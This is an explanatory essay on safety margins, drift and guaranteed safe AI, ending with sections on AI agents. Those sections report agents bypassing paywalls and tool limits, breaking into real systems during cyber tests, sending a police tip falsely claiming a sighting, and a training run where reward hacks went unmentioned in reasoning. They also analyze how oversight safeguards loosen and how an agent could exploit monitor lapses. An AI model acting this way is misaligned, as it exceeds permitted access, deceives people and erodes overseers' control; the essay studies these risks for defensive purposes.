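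A fixed standard is not enough if managers correct the work only after an accident. The warehouse floor gives no warning until it collapses, so they would correct nothing until the whole margin was gone. Managers who respond to minor incidents can act sooner, provided that these incidents become more common as the margin shrinks and people report them. In the confidence trap, common failures become rarer while the danger of a disaster grows, so people who judge safety by those failures would think the danger was shrinking.

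Defenders of Safety-II expect workers to make much of the correction by becoming more careful when conditions get worse. This is plausible for a crane operator who can read an accurate load gauge, or for railroad workers who hear on the radio that a train is coming. Lyneis and Madnick modeled fear of injury as having only a weak effect because research suggests that people respond poorly to rare or delayed harm. The effect is likely to be even weaker when the harm would fall on someone else, such as a patient when a nurse skips a check.

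Work can also stabilize at an unsafe level. *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches* (2022) simulates a workplace where people grow complacent unless they receive outside feedback. Without it, the share of tasks they do unsafely approaches a fixed worst-case level and stays there. The researchers built this tendency into the simulation, so it is not a finding about real workers, but it shows why stability alone does not prove that work is safe.

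Work can look steady even while something is pushing it toward the boundary. *Going Solid*, which Cook summarizes, treats work as stable when its position moves only a little. Cook adds that organizations can make work look stable by adjusting their resources to offset regular movements. A ward that calls in extra nurses every winter may have a steady record for years, then lose it when the budget for them disappears.

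### Measuring drift in software

Telling the two warehouses apart requires a record of both the work and the standard. Software is convenient for trying this because programs can count their own operations. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a monitor that would warn engineers before a series of locally successful changes pushes a system past its limits.

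The main example is retries. When a program's call to another program fails, the first program can try again. A retry often succeeds, but it adds work, so engineers limit the share of attempts that may be retries. The monitor saves an early record of the proportions of first tries and retries for each group of calls. It then reports how far the current pattern has moved from that record and in which direction it moved most recently. It also calculates which limit the system would reach first if it kept moving that way and how much more change that would take, but it does not predict when the system would reach that limit.

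In two of Krasnovsky's test runs, the programs had made 100 first attempts and 20 retries, so retries were 16.7% of the total, under a limit of 50%. The share had been falling in one run and rising in the other, but the two would have looked equally safe based on the current figure alone.

Krasnovsky then lowered the limit to 20% for the run in which retries were rising. The margin shrank from 33.3 to 3.3 percentage points, even though the software had not changed. The monitor records changes to the limit separately from changes in the work. Similar records at NASA would have shown that reviewers were moving the limit when they accepted damage to the O-rings.

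The tests so far are small. Krasnovsky recorded eight runs of a demonstration application, each a little over three minutes long, with scripted faults and with components that split, merged or changed. A monitor that kept using the original list of components made 48 wrong decisions about whether the software was within its limits. Two versions that tracked the changes could complete only 304 of 362 assessments, but made no wrong decisions in those. One of them used simple fractions, so the more elaborate mathematics made no difference to this result.

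Monitoring the logarithms of ratios instead of raw shares may help detect gradual changes sooner. In 250 pairs of runs, Krasnovsky slowly shifted processing capacity between components in one run of each pair and left the other unchanged. Both monitors detected every shift. The log-ratio monitor was about 50 seconds faster on average, but it gave nine false alarms, compared with six for the raw-share monitor. With a stricter threshold that reduced its false alarms to six, it was still about 39 seconds faster.

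Krasnovsky has not yet shown that crossing the chosen limits leads to service failures, that the projected path is a good forecast, or that engineers who act on the warnings prevent any harm. The monitor can distinguish a burst of retries that dies down from one that keeps growing, but it can identify dangerous growth only if someone has set the limit correctly. Each retry limit also applies to a single group of calls, so separate limits could miss a combination like the three checks that each averaged a 2% failure rate while their joint failures rose more than a hundredfold.

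## AI optimization up to a verified limit

A monitor like Krasnovsky's is only as good as the limits people set for it. Some AI safety researchers want to prove, before a system starts running, that it will stay within safe limits. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grouped several such proposals under the name "guaranteed safe AI" in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

An AI system that maximizes output within a proved limit will often run at that limit, like the warehouse robot at its top permitted speed. This case simplifies the dispute about human adjustments because nobody is tired, in a hurry or breaking a rule.

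### What the proof covers

A guaranteed safe AI system needs three things besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, including what the engineers are unsure about.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a proof, or a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, that other people can check.

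For the warehouse robot, the world model might consist of equations for braking on a dry floor, and the specification might be that a moving robot never touches a person. If somebody spills water on the floor, the proof no longer applies, because the braking equations describe only a dry floor.

Dalrymple and colleagues state that the guarantee holds relative to the world model. They calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a policy provably safe in the model for *n* steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error probability of one in 10,000 per step, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000, which a robot could take in a morning. The true probability may be higher, since a wrong model does not always lead to harm.

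They prefer this approach to relying on tests because testers can miss serious faults, and because test results apply only while conditions stay similar. Their example is a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely. Once other drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the record would no longer apply. A proof has the same weakness unless the world model allows for drivers changing their behavior.

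People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers can define a set of possible behaviors, instead of predicting exactly what a person will do, and have the verifier check the specification against every one. Warehouse workers could then vary how they work within that set without invalidating the proof, which Hollnagel would presumably welcome. But the robot would have to drive slowly enough to be safe under the most dangerous behavior in the set.

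Skeptics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker, because engineers have to understand every route to a disaster to rule it out, while an AI system needs to understand only one to cause it.

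### The proposal in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the Safeguarded AI program since mid-2024. The program was originally meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the program's director, explained that it had dropped plans to train specialized AI models because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities.

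The program has moved the £18 million set aside for that training to tools for writing and checking proofs, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, its revised plan of May 2026. Ammann, who now directs the program, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The program therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

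Software is a promising place to start because engineers can describe code exactly, whereas a chemical plant also depends on corrosion, the weather and the quality of its raw materials. In an earlier program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully, as AI systems produce more of the proofs. ARIA points out that a proof checker is hard for an AI system to game because a proof has to cover every case, not just those in a test. But the checker would still accept a valid proof that assumes a dry floor, even if the real floor is wet.

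Verification of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, has also advanced. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that check each rule in milliseconds and others that warn of a violation tens of seconds ahead. Translating ordinary language into formal specifications and applying the methods to large systems are still open problems.

### Why an optimizer stops at the limit

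Suppose a chemical reactor runs hotter as its output rises. Engineers model its temperature as 60 + 0.4*x* °C, where *x* is the output in tonnes a day, and the temperature must not exceed 100 °C. A controller that maximizes *x* will raise it to 100, where the modeled temperature reaches the limit. A one-line proof shows that the modeled temperature is at most 100 °C for every output up to 100 tonnes a day.

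The real reactor will not match the formula exactly. If the difference between the true and modeled temperatures is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the true temperature will exceed the limit half the time at *x* = 100. Reducing output by a tenth, to *x* = 90, lowers the modeled temperature to 96 °C, and the true temperature will then exceed the limit only 2.3% of the time, or about 22 times less often.

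These percentages assume that the error changes from hour to hour. If the error is constant, perhaps because the formula is badly calibrated, there is a 50% chance that the reactor is *always* too hot at full output. A crew that ran the reactor at different temperatures might notice that the formula was wrong. A controller that always uses the same setting gives people less chance to notice, so somebody has to measure the temperature independently.

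Something else may stop an optimizer before it reaches a safety limit. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied optimizers that rely on a learned model of a constraint. The chosen solution lay on the model's boundary in 64% of cases in one test problem and 70% in another.

Engineers can reduce the danger by including uncertainty in the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. Suppose the specification allows the true temperature to exceed 100 °C at most 0.1% of the time. The modeled temperature then has to stay about 6.2 °C below the limit, and the controller will run at about 84.5 tonnes. It is still operating at a limit, because it uses the whole 0.1% allowance. If the standard deviation is really 3 °C, the reactor will be too hot about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the specification allows. The controller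 keeps only the margin the engineers specified, so any error in their estimate of the uncertainty directly affects safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimize. The reactor's temperature specification is of this kind, because the controller gains nothing from cooling the reactor further than required. But the pressure to optimize comes from the output goal, which has no upper bound. If customers need only 85 tonnes a day, the engineers could set that as the goal. The modeled temperature would then be 94 °C, and the true temperature would exceed the limit about 0.13% of the time.

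### The case for running close to the limit

A human crew might leave a larger margin than the controller and still be no safer. Suppose the crew keeps the modeled temperature at 94 °C on average, but its settings vary with a standard deviation of 2 °C, independently of the model error. The combined standard deviation is about 2.8 °C, so the reactor is too hot 1.7% of the time. A perfectly steady controller is subject only to the model error, so it can run at about 95.8 °C with the same risk and produce 89.4 tonnes a day, compared with the crew's average of 85.

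Part of the margin was there only to absorb the crew's own inconsistency, so a more consistent operator can safely work without that part. Rasmussen's preference for a visible boundary over an excessive margin supports the same conclusion, as long as the boundary is in the right place.

Defenders of Safety-II could object that the crew's adjustments are not independent of the model error, since people vary their work *because* conditions vary. If the crew tends to turn the reactor down when it is running hotter than the formula predicts, its variability makes the reactor safer. If tired workers tend to set it too high in hot weather, when the formula also underestimates the temperature, their variability makes it more dangerous. The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the crew's adjustments and the model error:

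| Correlation | Combined standard deviation | Time above 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (adjustments tend to offset the error) | 2.0 °C | 0.13% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 2.8 °C | 1.7% |
| +0.5 (adjustments tend to add to the error) | 3.5 °C | 4.2% |

At a correlation of −0.5, the crew matches the steady controller and could also run at 95.8 °C with a 1.7% risk. At a stronger negative correlation, the crew is better. The numbers are invented, but the example reduces the dispute about variability to a correlation that engineers could measure by comparing the crew's settings with the temperature error hour by hour.

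A controller with an accurate thermometer can also respond to errors, and probably faster than people can. The crew's remaining advantage would be noticing what no instrument records, such as an odd smell or a pump that sounds wrong. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that human variability fills the gaps between a design and reality. They cite a study of anesthesia teams who needed an elaborate setup of a new monitoring system before each procedure to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The designers had not planned for this, and the teams came to call the resulting display the "normal" screen.

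People also adjust limits to suit the conditions. In EUROCONTROL's 2014 white paper, *Systems Thinking for Safety*, a Swiss air traffic controller describes handling 90 takeoffs and landings in an hour at an airport with a declared capacity of 75. This works when staff and equipment are in good shape, but the job is a struggle at other times. An optimizer with a fixed limit of 75 would never use the extra capacity on a good day, and it might schedule 75 on a day when the staff could safely handle only 60. But a long series of successful hours at 90 could persuade managers to expect 90 every day.

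### Selecting the model's mistakes

Comparing the steady controller with the crew leaves out a danger specific to optimization. An optimizer may compare thousands of plans and choose the one that looks best. That plan can look best because the model's estimate of it is wrong.

Suppose the controller considers 100 ways of running the reactor, all with a true margin of 4 °C. The model predicts each plan's margin with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 2 °C. The largest of 100 errors averages about 5 °C, so the plan with the largest predicted margin appears to have about 9 °C. If the engineers require a predicted margin of only 6 °C, the controller can use the other 3 °C to produce another 7.5 tonnes a day. If raising output doesn't change the error, the true margin falls to 1 °C, even though nobody has relaxed a rule and the model is still right on average across the 100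 plans.

The overstatement grows slowly as the search widens, averaging about 3 °C with ten plans and nearly 8 °C with 10,000. It is smaller when the plans share much of their error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, choosing the best of 100 plans overstates the margin by only 2.5 °C, but the shared error affects every plan, so choosing a different one will not avoid it.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. Engineers can subtract the expected overstatement from the winning plan's margin. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that such corrections make the estimate for the chosen plan more accurate but do not help find a better plan. It proposes considering statistical confidence during the search and trading some expected benefit for stronger evidence that the benefit is real.

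A standard way to set a safety margin is to test the model on randomly chosen inputs and make the margin large enough to cover about 90% of its errors. Thind and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a margin set this way covered only 17% of the decisions that an optimizer returned. Their test problems included designing water networks, where a design that passed the model's check could leave some junctions with too little pressure.

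Thind and colleagues also prove that good coverage of random inputs does not by itself limit the risk of unsafe decisions. In their example, the true constraint depends on two inputs, but the model includes only one. The optimizer always raises that input to the modeled limit and, depending on the objective, sets the omitted input to either its safest or its most dangerous value. The share of unsafe decisions can therefore be anything from zero to 100%, depending on how often each kind of objective occurs. Requiring 99% coverage instead of 90% would not change that share.

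Their remedy is to test the decisions the optimizer actually makes. Engineers run it on a sample of objectives, check each result with an accurate simulator, and use those results to set the margin. This keeps the share of unsafe decisions below a chosen target, at a chosen confidence level, for new objectives of the same kind. At equal cost, the method produced no more unsafe decisions than the alternatives in 57 of 62 comparisons. Engineers would have to repeat the test if prices or demand changed enough to lead the optimizer to decisions unlike those tested.

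A worst-case proof avoids this problem. If engineers can show that the temperature error never exceeds 6 °C under any plan, the optimizer cannot find a plan where it does. Formal verification has this advantage over margins based on average performance only if the bound holds for every setting the optimizer can choose, including settings that no human crew has tried.

Errors in a model can also make a system too cautious. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a program that planned paths around an obstacle. When its measurements of distance from danger included random errors, the program stopped short of its goal, probably because a single point that looked unsafe could rule out a path. When the distances were exact but the program's model of its own motion had the speed wrong by 80%, it planned safe paths but then broke its limits in three of five runs.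 A proof that relied on the same wrong model would miss such failures. The experiment had too few runs, and tested only one size of speed error, so it cannot show which kind of mistake is generally worse.

### Algorithmic and heuristic trade-offs

In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel wrote that machines cannot make the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off "unless it is part of their design or programming", and that even then it differs from the human version because it is "algorithmic rather than heuristic". He therefore allowed that machines could make the trade-off, and his remark does not imply that people make it more safely.

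The description fits the reactor controller well. The engineers made the trade-off when they chose the output goal and the temperature limit, and the controller applies it the same way every hour. Hollnagel's rule that efficiency in the present requires thoroughness in the past also fits, because the engineers did the thorough work of the proof in advance so that the controller could run fast.

*Principle 7. Trade-offs* describes people as trying to be "as thorough as necessary, but as efficient as possible", which could almost be a definition of constrained optimization. The nurse and the controller differ in who decides how much thoroughness is necessary, and when. A nurse can reconsider at every dose, but the engineers decided once for the controller, before they knew what conditions it would face today.

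Hollnagel and Dekker explain how a fixed set of rules can fail. They describe a machine as a finite automaton, with a list of inputs it can recognize, a set of internal states, and rules for moving between those states. If it receives an unlisted input, it may do nothing or fall back on a default, and if it misinterprets an input, it may end up in a state nobody anticipated. But they consider this model useless for describing machines that work with people, and prefer the idea of a cognitive system, which adapts, can view a problem in more than one way, and draws on heuristic knowledge.

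Many current AI systems seem closer to that second description. When a coding agent decides whether to run one more test before it finishes, its choice usually comes from training rather than from a formula an engineer wrote for weighing time against risk. The agent is algorithmic in that it runs on a computer, but its decision may work much like a person's "it looks fine". Hollnagel's distinction therefore separates people from the reactor controller more clearly than from AI agents. This is an inference from the 2009 remark, which predates such agents.

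Making the same trade-off at every plant can also spread one mistake widely. If 100 plants use the same controller and its formula allows too high a temperature, all 100 will run too hot at once. A hundred crews would run their reactors at somewhat different temperatures, and those differences might reveal the mistake.

### EUROCONTROL's three questions

*Systems Thinking for Safety* gives managers three questions about variability: whether performance varies within acceptable limits, whether the system is operating within the desired boundaries, and whether adjustments are leading to drift. EUROCONTROL wrote them for air traffic management, so applying them to the reactor controller is an inference. The verdicts attributed here to each school are also inferences.

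The controller appears to do well on variability, since it hardly varies. But the white paper adds that the tolerance for variability can change. If the river that cools the reactor warms up in summer, a setting that was safe in March may be dangerous in August. A Safety-II advocate would ask whether the controller responds to such changes, and might find its steadiness worrying. Ale and colleagues, who want to reduce variability as far as possible, would probably consider the steadiness an advantage, but would still want the engineers to analyze how a warmer river affects the reactor.

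At 100 tonnes, the controller always stays within the modeled limit but exceeds the real one half the time. All the schools would presumably reject this once they knew about the model error. They would disagree about 95.8 °C, where the controller matches the crew's risk. Rasmussen might accept it if the operators could see the true temperature and recover when it exceeded the limit. Leveson would apply her three conditions, asking whether anyone could detect the overheating in time, understand it and reverse it.

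The comparison with the crew also left out the margin needed for recovery. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the true temperature passes 98 °C. With a steady controller, the temperature would be above that point 2.3% of the time at 94 °C and 13% of the time at 95.8 °C. Operators who heard the alarm that often would soon be tempted to ignore it or raise the threshold. A margin therefore absorbs errors and makes warnings more meaningful, so two operating points with the same chance of exceeding the limit may not be equally safe.

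Guaranteed safe AI includes ways to recover. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they are about to fail. The backup has a smaller safety specification and relies on weaker assumptions. Ammann likewise describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. This could satisfy Leveson's conditions if the monitor can detect the broken assumption. The warehouse robot, for example, would need to detect a wet floor in time to slow down.

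A controller with fixed settings does not drift by becoming used to small violations, as NASA's engineers did, but the people in charge of it can loosen the safeguards around it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, by Denney and Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how this could happen to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline. If the estimate becomes unreliable because the markings are hard to see, a safeguard should stop the aircraft from using it.

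In an invented example, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 tests before the aircraft enters service. To get more use out of the runway, the operators then let the network's estimate drift further before the safeguard activates. By the original standard, the safeguard now fails in four of ten taxiing operations. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a factor of 1.49, but stays in the same official risk category. The operators next allow the aircraft to stray further from the centerline before it brakes. The chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, 15 times the original figure, and there may still have been no accident.

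Denney and Pai recommend tracking the ratio of the current risk to the approved risk, which can reveal an increase that the categories hide. But a ratio based on ten operations is very uncertain. Even if the safeguard's true failure rate were still 25%, there would be about a 22% chance of it failing in at least four of the ten. Most of the initial increase comes from the estimate of how often the markings are obscured, which rises by a third, while the safeguard's estimated failure rate rises by only a seventh. Managers would need to separate the two to know whether to tighten the safeguard or repaint the runway.

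Pressure for output can also use up the benefit of automation. The law of stretched systems, which Hollnagel repeated in a 2018 presentation, would predict this. If a steady controller replaced the crew and stayed at 94 °C, the reactor would be too hot 0.13% of the time instead of 1.7%. Raising the temperature to 95.8 °C would produce 4.4 extra tonnes a day but bring the time spent too hot back to 1.7%. The managers might have good reasons for this choice, but they could not also claim that automation had made the reactor safer.

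### Evidence that would change the verdicts

A Safety-II advocate who distrusts the controller should change their mind if the crew's adjustments do not offset the model error. The plant's records could show this if they include the settings the crew chose and an independent measurement of the temperature. The advocate would also want to know how often people had prevented trouble that no sensor detected. If this almost never happened in several years of ordinary work, the controller's inability to do it would matter little.

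Anyone who trusts the controller because of its proof should also examine its errors by comparing predicted and measured temperatures at the settings the controller chose. The model may be accurate on average but wrong at those settings. If the errors were larger there than elsewhere, or mostly in the dangerous direction, that would be a reason to lower the limit even though the proof was valid.

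Rasmussen's support would depend on tests of recovery. Engineers could disturb the reactor at a safe temperature, perhaps by reducing the cooling, and time how long the monitor and backup took to respond. Leveson would probably also ask for a written list of the assumptions behind the proof and regular checks that they still held. If nobody could name the assumptions, or if the backup needed ten minutes and the reactor could overheat in five, both Rasmussen and Leveson should reject the controller at any temperature near the limit.

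Ale and colleagues would ask which protections the company dropped because it had a proof. If it canceled a relief valve or inspected the reactor less often, the controller would have replaced engineering, much as a crew that always copes does. They would have much less to object to if the company added the controller and kept the plant's other protections.

Waiting for violations is a slow way to collect this evidence. To show with 95% confidence that the reactor is too hot less than 0.1% of the time, engineers would need about 3,000 independent readings, none of them too hot. If each error lasts a day, collecting them would take more than eight years. Recording how far the temperature was from the prediction is faster, because every reading then contributes information. With 100 independent readings, engineers could estimate the standard deviation to within about 14%, assuming the errors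 follow a normal distribution. They would still know little about the rare, very large errors that a relief valve is meant to handle.

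## AI agents that work around restrictions, and safeguards that loosen

AI agents that browse websites, write code and run commands can sometimes choose to work around a restriction, unlike a reactor controller with a fixed temperature limit. The instructions they receive are often as incomplete as those given to a nurse. In 2026 several AI companies published accounts of what their models did when a restriction interfered with a task.

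Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers tests and everyday work with the company's Claude models. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases, it met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

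Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* (Kanchwala) describes how Claude obtained total vote counts from a dashboard whose data is normally sold for a fee. Claude did not view or change any voter's registration. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes another case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though it had seen nobody.

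Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company still cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

The company had already disclosed four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*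 (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organizations.

### How often agents do this

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%. Anthropic's own search produced a far lower rate, less than one in 100 million. Its staff scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. They found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

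Neither number is a general rate of misbehavior. The British test combined a hard security challenge with an open connection, and the testers had disabled the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. In most of the 481 million transcripts, Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

A figure from ordinary monitoring has the same problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, or single responses. If only one completion in 1,000 involved a restriction the model could get around, a rate just under 0.01% would mean that it got around almost one in ten of those restrictions. Judging how an agent responds to restrictions also requires counting the times it met one and stopped.

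AI companies are much better placed to do this than hospitals. Researchers had to follow nurses for weeks to learn how they gave medicines, whereas a company can keep a transcript of nearly everything an agent does. But the records are only useful if people search them well. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. It missed a set from agents that also had internet access, and staff didn't discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August, when they were assembling transcripts for outside evaluators.

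### Penalizing what a model writes

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for problems such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good grade in training without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to Argon or any other production model.

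Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that over the course of training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages are easier to compare as counts. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, which is only an approximation, 100 hacks at the start of training would correspond to these figures:

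| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth. Terminology fell much more, perhaps because the model discussed each hack more briefly or wrote less often about hacks it then rejected. A manager who tracked only the terminology would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

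In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, hacking terms stayed about as frequent throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although the evidence is only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

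Hollnagel and Leveson both expect people to behave similarly, disclosing less when the information can be used against them. The closest parallel to Google's run is a hospital that disciplines nurses for *recording* workarounds. The nurses will probably record fewer, and the hospital won't know whether they are using fewer.

The parallel does not extend to why the information disappears. A nurse who leaves a workaround out of the record does so deliberately, knowing that reporting it could bring trouble. Training could have produced the model's omission without any understanding or choice on the model's part, because it makes whatever scores badly less likely, and writing about shortcuts scored badly. The reported figures don't establish that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

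The remedy also differs. If a hospital stops punishing nurses and convinces them that the change is real, it may hear about workarounds again. Promising the model immunity would not reverse its training, so Google's engineers would have to retrain it or go back to a version saved before the penalty took effect. Unlike hospital managers, they can also hide the reasoning from the process that assigns the grades.

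British pharmacists who lent medicine to patients waiting for a prescription broke a rule to achieve its purpose, whereas a reward hack satisfies the grader but leaves the task undone or badly done. Advocates of Safety-II want to hear about deviations because many of them are useful. That reason does not apply to reward hacks, but engineers still need to hear about them so that they can fix the grading.

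*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The decline is stronger evidence of improvement if the testers looked for cheating in the finished work rather than in what the models wrote about it.

### Safeguards that loosen together

An agent's safety depends both on its own behavior and on the people who restrict its access, review its code and monitor its activity. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied how these safeguards could weaken at a company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. They were concerned with loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

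They used FRAM, Hollnagel's method for tracing how ordinary variations combine, alongside two methods from the systems approach that Leveson favors. Their FRAM model has six functions. A developer gives the agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether to accept the code, and a monitoring team looks for suspicious activity. Two background functions supply the computers and set the policies that govern the rest.

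The same policies shape all four activities, so if the policies loosen, every safeguard loosens at once. The monitoring team also examines a session only after it ends, so its warning may come after the company has accepted the code.

The researchers then asked what could happen if several functions were at the sloppier but still acceptable end of their normal range at once. They identified four patterns.

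In correlated control drift, people make a series of reasonable adjustments over weeks or months. They grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and do not withdraw them. They delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, much as a nurse might drop a second check that has never found an error. They leave the agent's standing instructions unchanged after an upgrade. These changes reduce the safety margin together because they all respond to the same pressures: productivity, too many false alarms and growing trust in the agent. As with the three checks that were weak on the same days, a company that audited each safeguard separately could miss the combined effect.

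Safeguards can also loosen while the rules stay the same. Suppose a company's reviewers have a combined 40 hours a day and the agent submits 80 changes, so each change gets half an hour. If the agent later submits 400 a day, each gets only six minutes, even though a human still reviews every change, as the policy requires.

In the next pattern, model swap discontinuity, the company upgrades the model behind the agent and the agent's behavior changes overnight, but the monitors are still calibrated to the old model. This is the easiest of the four patterns to guard against because the company chooses when to upgrade and could wait until it has recalibrated the monitors.

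Codebase saturation is slower. The agent uses the company's existing code as a guide for writing new code, and each change it contributes becomes part of that guide. If it regularly fails to test what happens when a user leaves a field blank, examples without that test accumulate, and both the agent and its reviewers may come to see the omission as normal. The standard shifts toward what the agent already does, just as the warehouse managers kept lowering the margin they required.

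The last pattern is rationale-anchored review. The agent submits an explanation along with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent claims, which is a narrower question than whether the code is safe. Carlucci and colleagues point out that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can be anchored by the explanation. A company could test for this by planting faults in some changes and withholding the explanation from half the reviewers until they had examined the code.

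With the other two methods, Carlucci and colleagues found gaps that make drift harder to stop. In the companies' published safety frameworks, they could identify who enforces the agent's permissions but not who keeps them up to date. The frameworks name someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit is complete, but no one who can cut it back. An order to shut down an agent could also come too late if the warning is delayed or the company's decision procedure takes too long. Such people and procedures may exist without being public.

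### What the FRAM study could not observe

FRAM is meant for studying work-as-done, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They acknowledge that they modeled work-as-imagined at a generic company. Their patterns are therefore predictions about where drift could occur, with no evidence yet that it has. They also used a language model to help suggest candidate patterns, which may have influenced which ones they considered. They discarded two ideas, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and another because it amounted to ordinary software quality control. This suggests that the method did not simply confirm every worry they brought to it.

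Companies could test the predictions with records they probably already have. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much agent activity is monitored, how long people take to act on an alert, how many changes the agent submits relative to the reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because details of the gaps could help an attacker. The records would show whether several safeguards were loosening in the same months, which a single inspection could not.

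A more basic limit of FRAM is its assumption that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. None of the four patterns requires an agent to scheme, but an agent that deliberately looked for weak safeguards would make the analysis far too optimistic. Suppose a company has ten safeguards, and each lapses independently on 1% of days. Any single lapse could let something harmful through. An ordinary mistake that depends on one particular safeguard gets through on 1% of days, but an agent that could see all ten and wait for a lapse would find an opening on almost 10% of days. A strong optimizer that tried many routes to a high score and kept whichever one worked could have a similar effect without intending to escape control.

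Analysts using FRAM also normally assume that technology varies little and people vary a lot. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop that assumption because an AI agent may behave quite differently on similar tasks. They suggest extending the method to cover functions that are neither human nor conventionally technological.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are more confident that existing safety science fits AI. They argue that AI systems are less novel than people in the field suppose, and that the technology industry already has the conditions that preceded earlier disasters, including constant rush, weak internal controls and cultures of "no bad news". In their example, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence to use it in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently in important ways. A company makes a similar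 inference when it relies on monitors calibrated to last year's model.

Kroll and colleagues also write that investigators should generally assume that the people who operate a system act in good faith and use their best judgment given what they know. They apply this assumption to people and treat the model as a component. They regard good test scores for alignment or robustness as necessary but not enough to show that the whole system is safe. An investigator could therefore accept everything they say about developers and reviewers without making the same assumption about the agent.

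### Whether agents deserve the benefit of the doubt

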